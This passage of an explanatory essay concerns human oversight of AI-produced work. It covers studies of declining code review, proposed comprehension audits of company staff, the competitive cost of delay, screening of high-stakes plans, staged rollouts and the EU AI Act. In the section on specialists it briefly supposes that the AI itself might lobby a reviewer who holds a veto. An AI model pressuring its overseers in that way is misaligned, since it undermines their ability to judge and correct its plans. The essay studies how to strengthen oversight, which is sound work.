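| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes the company handled before, it later handled 310. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. People did more reviews in total, but most of the extra ones were approvals without comment.

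The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though He and colleagues point out that this measure misses outages and code that is hard to maintain. Most of the changes were ordinary features and repairs, which a reviewer could probably understand if she took the time. If understanding a change took three months of study, she would be under more pressure to approve it without comment.

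The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed made similar compromises. They found agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The researchers call this "efficient, not perfect" oversight. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, so other workplaces may differ. In both studies, people kept the work moving by checking it less closely. A hospital board with a backlog of plans could likewise cut a three-month course to an afternoon.

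### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes catching this kind of decline by having independent auditors test whether AI companies' staff understand the research that AI does for them. The researchers also studied code review in 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments that human reviewers wrote per line of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for other changes. The second group may include undetected AI-written code.

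The auditors examine a *contribution*, a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training method or an experiment and its conclusions. One contribution may involve hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted the results are responsible for the contribution, however much of the work AI did.

The auditors first study the contribution without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, which lasts perhaps 90 minutes and resembles an oral examination. Team members explain how the system works, how it can fail and why they made the main decisions. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. At least one person present must be able to answer adequately on each important aspect. The auditors grade what the team understood when it approved the work, so cramming for the meeting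 shouldn't count.

If the team fails, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the contribution until the team closes the gap. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company withdraws the affected releases. If the gap is smaller, the team passes conditionally and gets a deadline for fixing it. Teams can appeal, and managers may not punish individuals for a poor result.

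The auditors would choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as very little human review. If teams fail to understand a quarter of their contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Nobody has yet run such a pilot, but Bodkin and colleagues estimate that one with 22 audits would occupy two auditors for three months and take about 150 hours of the company's time.

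Auditing 22 random plans a quarter would take far less labor than employing 90 full-time learners, but it would miss most dangerous plans. In the example with 200 plans a month, any particular plan would have less than a 4% chance of an audit. The audits could still reveal that a company is losing control of its research.

Audits would also help less with concepts that only an AI has. Staff would have to explain a trained model's behavior only as far as the industry already understands it. A team could therefore pass by accurately describing a new training method, even if nobody knew why it worked. Someone would also have to teach the auditors about the work before they could ask about it. Still, a team that might be audited next week has a reason to learn before it approves something.

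### The case against waiting

The main objection to teaching first is competition. Suppose two companies have equally good AI, but only one teaches its reviewers before it acts. The other carries out its AI's plans three months sooner, earns money from them, learns from the results and uses both to build better AI. If most of those plans turn out well, it pulls ahead. The careful company loses customers and eventually its influence over how anyone uses AI, so its caution no longer protects anyone.

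The faster AI improves, the more progress a company gives up by waiting. The Rundown AI reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times, a company that waits three months gives up as much progress as it once would have in nearly six. Progress on such tasks may not carry over to less clearly defined research.

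Companies seem to feel this pressure even when they see the danger. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in September, while the company was describing how AI was speeding up its research.

Staff who are taught may also get more out of AI, a benefit the argument leaves out. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions. When people knew more about the subject they were working on, the AI did more work per instruction and sessions succeeded more often. Experts may have chosen different tasks, so their knowledge might not explain the whole difference.

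When a hospital waits, the delay mainly harms patients. Suppose a sound plan would save ten lives a month, but there is a 10% chance that the plan has a fatal flaw that teaching would expose. Waiting three months loses $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ lives on average. Teaching first is worth it if the flaw would kill more than 270 people, because $0.1 \times 270 = 27$. On these numbers, the hospital should not delay a plan for a single ward, but it should probably delay one for a whole country.

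### Teaching only for high-stakes plans

An organisation could therefore reserve teaching for plans that could do great or irreversible harm. If ten plans a month need a new concept and two of them are of this kind, 18 people would be studying instead of 90, and the other eight plans could go ahead. The organisation would fall behind its rivals only on the plans where a mistake would do the most harm.

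However, someone has to pick out those plans before anyone understands them. The antibiotic schedule used two approved drugs that the physician knew well, so she could easily have classed it as routine. It also looked reversible because doctors could go back to the old drugs, but the resistant bacteria might remain even then.

Screening mistakes can also cancel out what screening saves. Suppose screeners catch eight of the ten plans that need a new concept and wrongly flag 10% of the other 190. They would send 27 plans for teaching, which would keep 243 people studying, and would still miss two plans a month. If the organisation fully investigated 17 randomly chosen plans from those the screeners let through, it would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding either missed plan. Over a year of such checks, it would very probably learn that its screeners were missing plans, but too late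 to catch most of them.

Screeners can judge a plan by things they can see without understanding the concepts behind it, such as how many people it affects and how quickly anyone could stop it. They can also ask reviewers to predict the result of a small trial. If the reviewers get it wrong, or disagree widely, they may be missing a concept. Screeners could also require the AI to list the ideas its plan depends on, and have an independent expert look for omissions. None of these checks can reliably catch a danger that nobody has imagined, so screeners should probably assume that reviewers need teaching before they judge a plan that affects millions of people, unless someone can show that they don't.

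He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which code changes may skip human review. The same advice makes sense for an AI's plans, because a manager with a deadline will be tempted to label an awkward plan as routine.

### Teaching a few specialists

An organisation could teach one specialist per plan instead of three reviewers, which would cut the number of learners from 90 to 30. It could also assign each specialist a field, such as infection or staffing, so that she can reuse what she learns. She would still have to learn a concept before judging the first plan that needs it, but she could judge later plans without that delay.

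Gaube and colleagues describe how organisations can divide oversight among several people. In a hospital, one person might check individual results, a senior doctor might review borderline cases, and engineers might watch for trends. Only the people who judge the unfamiliar part of a plan would then have to learn the concept.

But if the specialist can only advise a board that doesn't understand the plan and fears falling behind, the board may overrule her. If she had a veto, she could stop a bad plan, but everyone who wanted it approved, perhaps including the AI, would concentrate on persuading her. She may also leave. Bodkin and colleagues suggest allowing about two months for coworkers to regain an understanding of an important system after its expert leaves. Having at least two specialists in each field would avoid that gap but double the cost.

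### Learning while the plan runs

Starting the plan on a small scale while reviewers study would also avoid most of the delay. The hospital network could try the schedule on three wards for three months, then extend it if the reviewers have passed their test and the results are good. Patients on those wards would benefit right away if the plan is sound, and the reviewers would have real cases to learn from.

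This works best when harm appears quickly and stays small. Suppose a ward normally has ten resistant infections in three months, and the schedule raises that to 12. Three wards would have 36 infections instead of 30, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. Thirty wards would have 360 instead of 300, which is more than three standard deviations above normal and unlikely to be chance. A trial kept small for safety may therefore miss the harm. Laboratory tests on each patient's bacteria would give an earlier warning, but the hospital would have to know which resistance to test for.

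Some plans have no small first stage. For example, a company can't release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, to a few people and be sure of getting them back. When a plan does have a small first stage, three good months may persuade managers that the reviewers' course is unnecessary. To prevent that, the organisation could make approval expire on a fixed date unless the reviewers have passed the course by then.

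### Rules for every developer

If every developer had to teach its reviewers before deployment, none would lose ground to the others. The European Union's AI Act already covers companies based elsewhere if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people there use the systems' output. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains why this may not be enough. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The Act also leaves much of the detail to standards that industry helps to write, and governments struggle to pay for the expertise that enforcement needs.

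The Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand what those systems can and can't do, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how well. They also point out that rules triggered by a public release don't cover companies' internal use of models before release, where much automated AI research happens.

A rule about teaching would also have to be checkable. Inspectors could easily confirm that a company had waited three months, but its staff might have learned nothing in that time. Inspectors would learn more by testing the reviewers on unfamiliar cases or running comprehension audits. Companies would be more likely to accept such tests if their rivals had to pass them too, but a rival in a country without the rule would still have its three-month lead.
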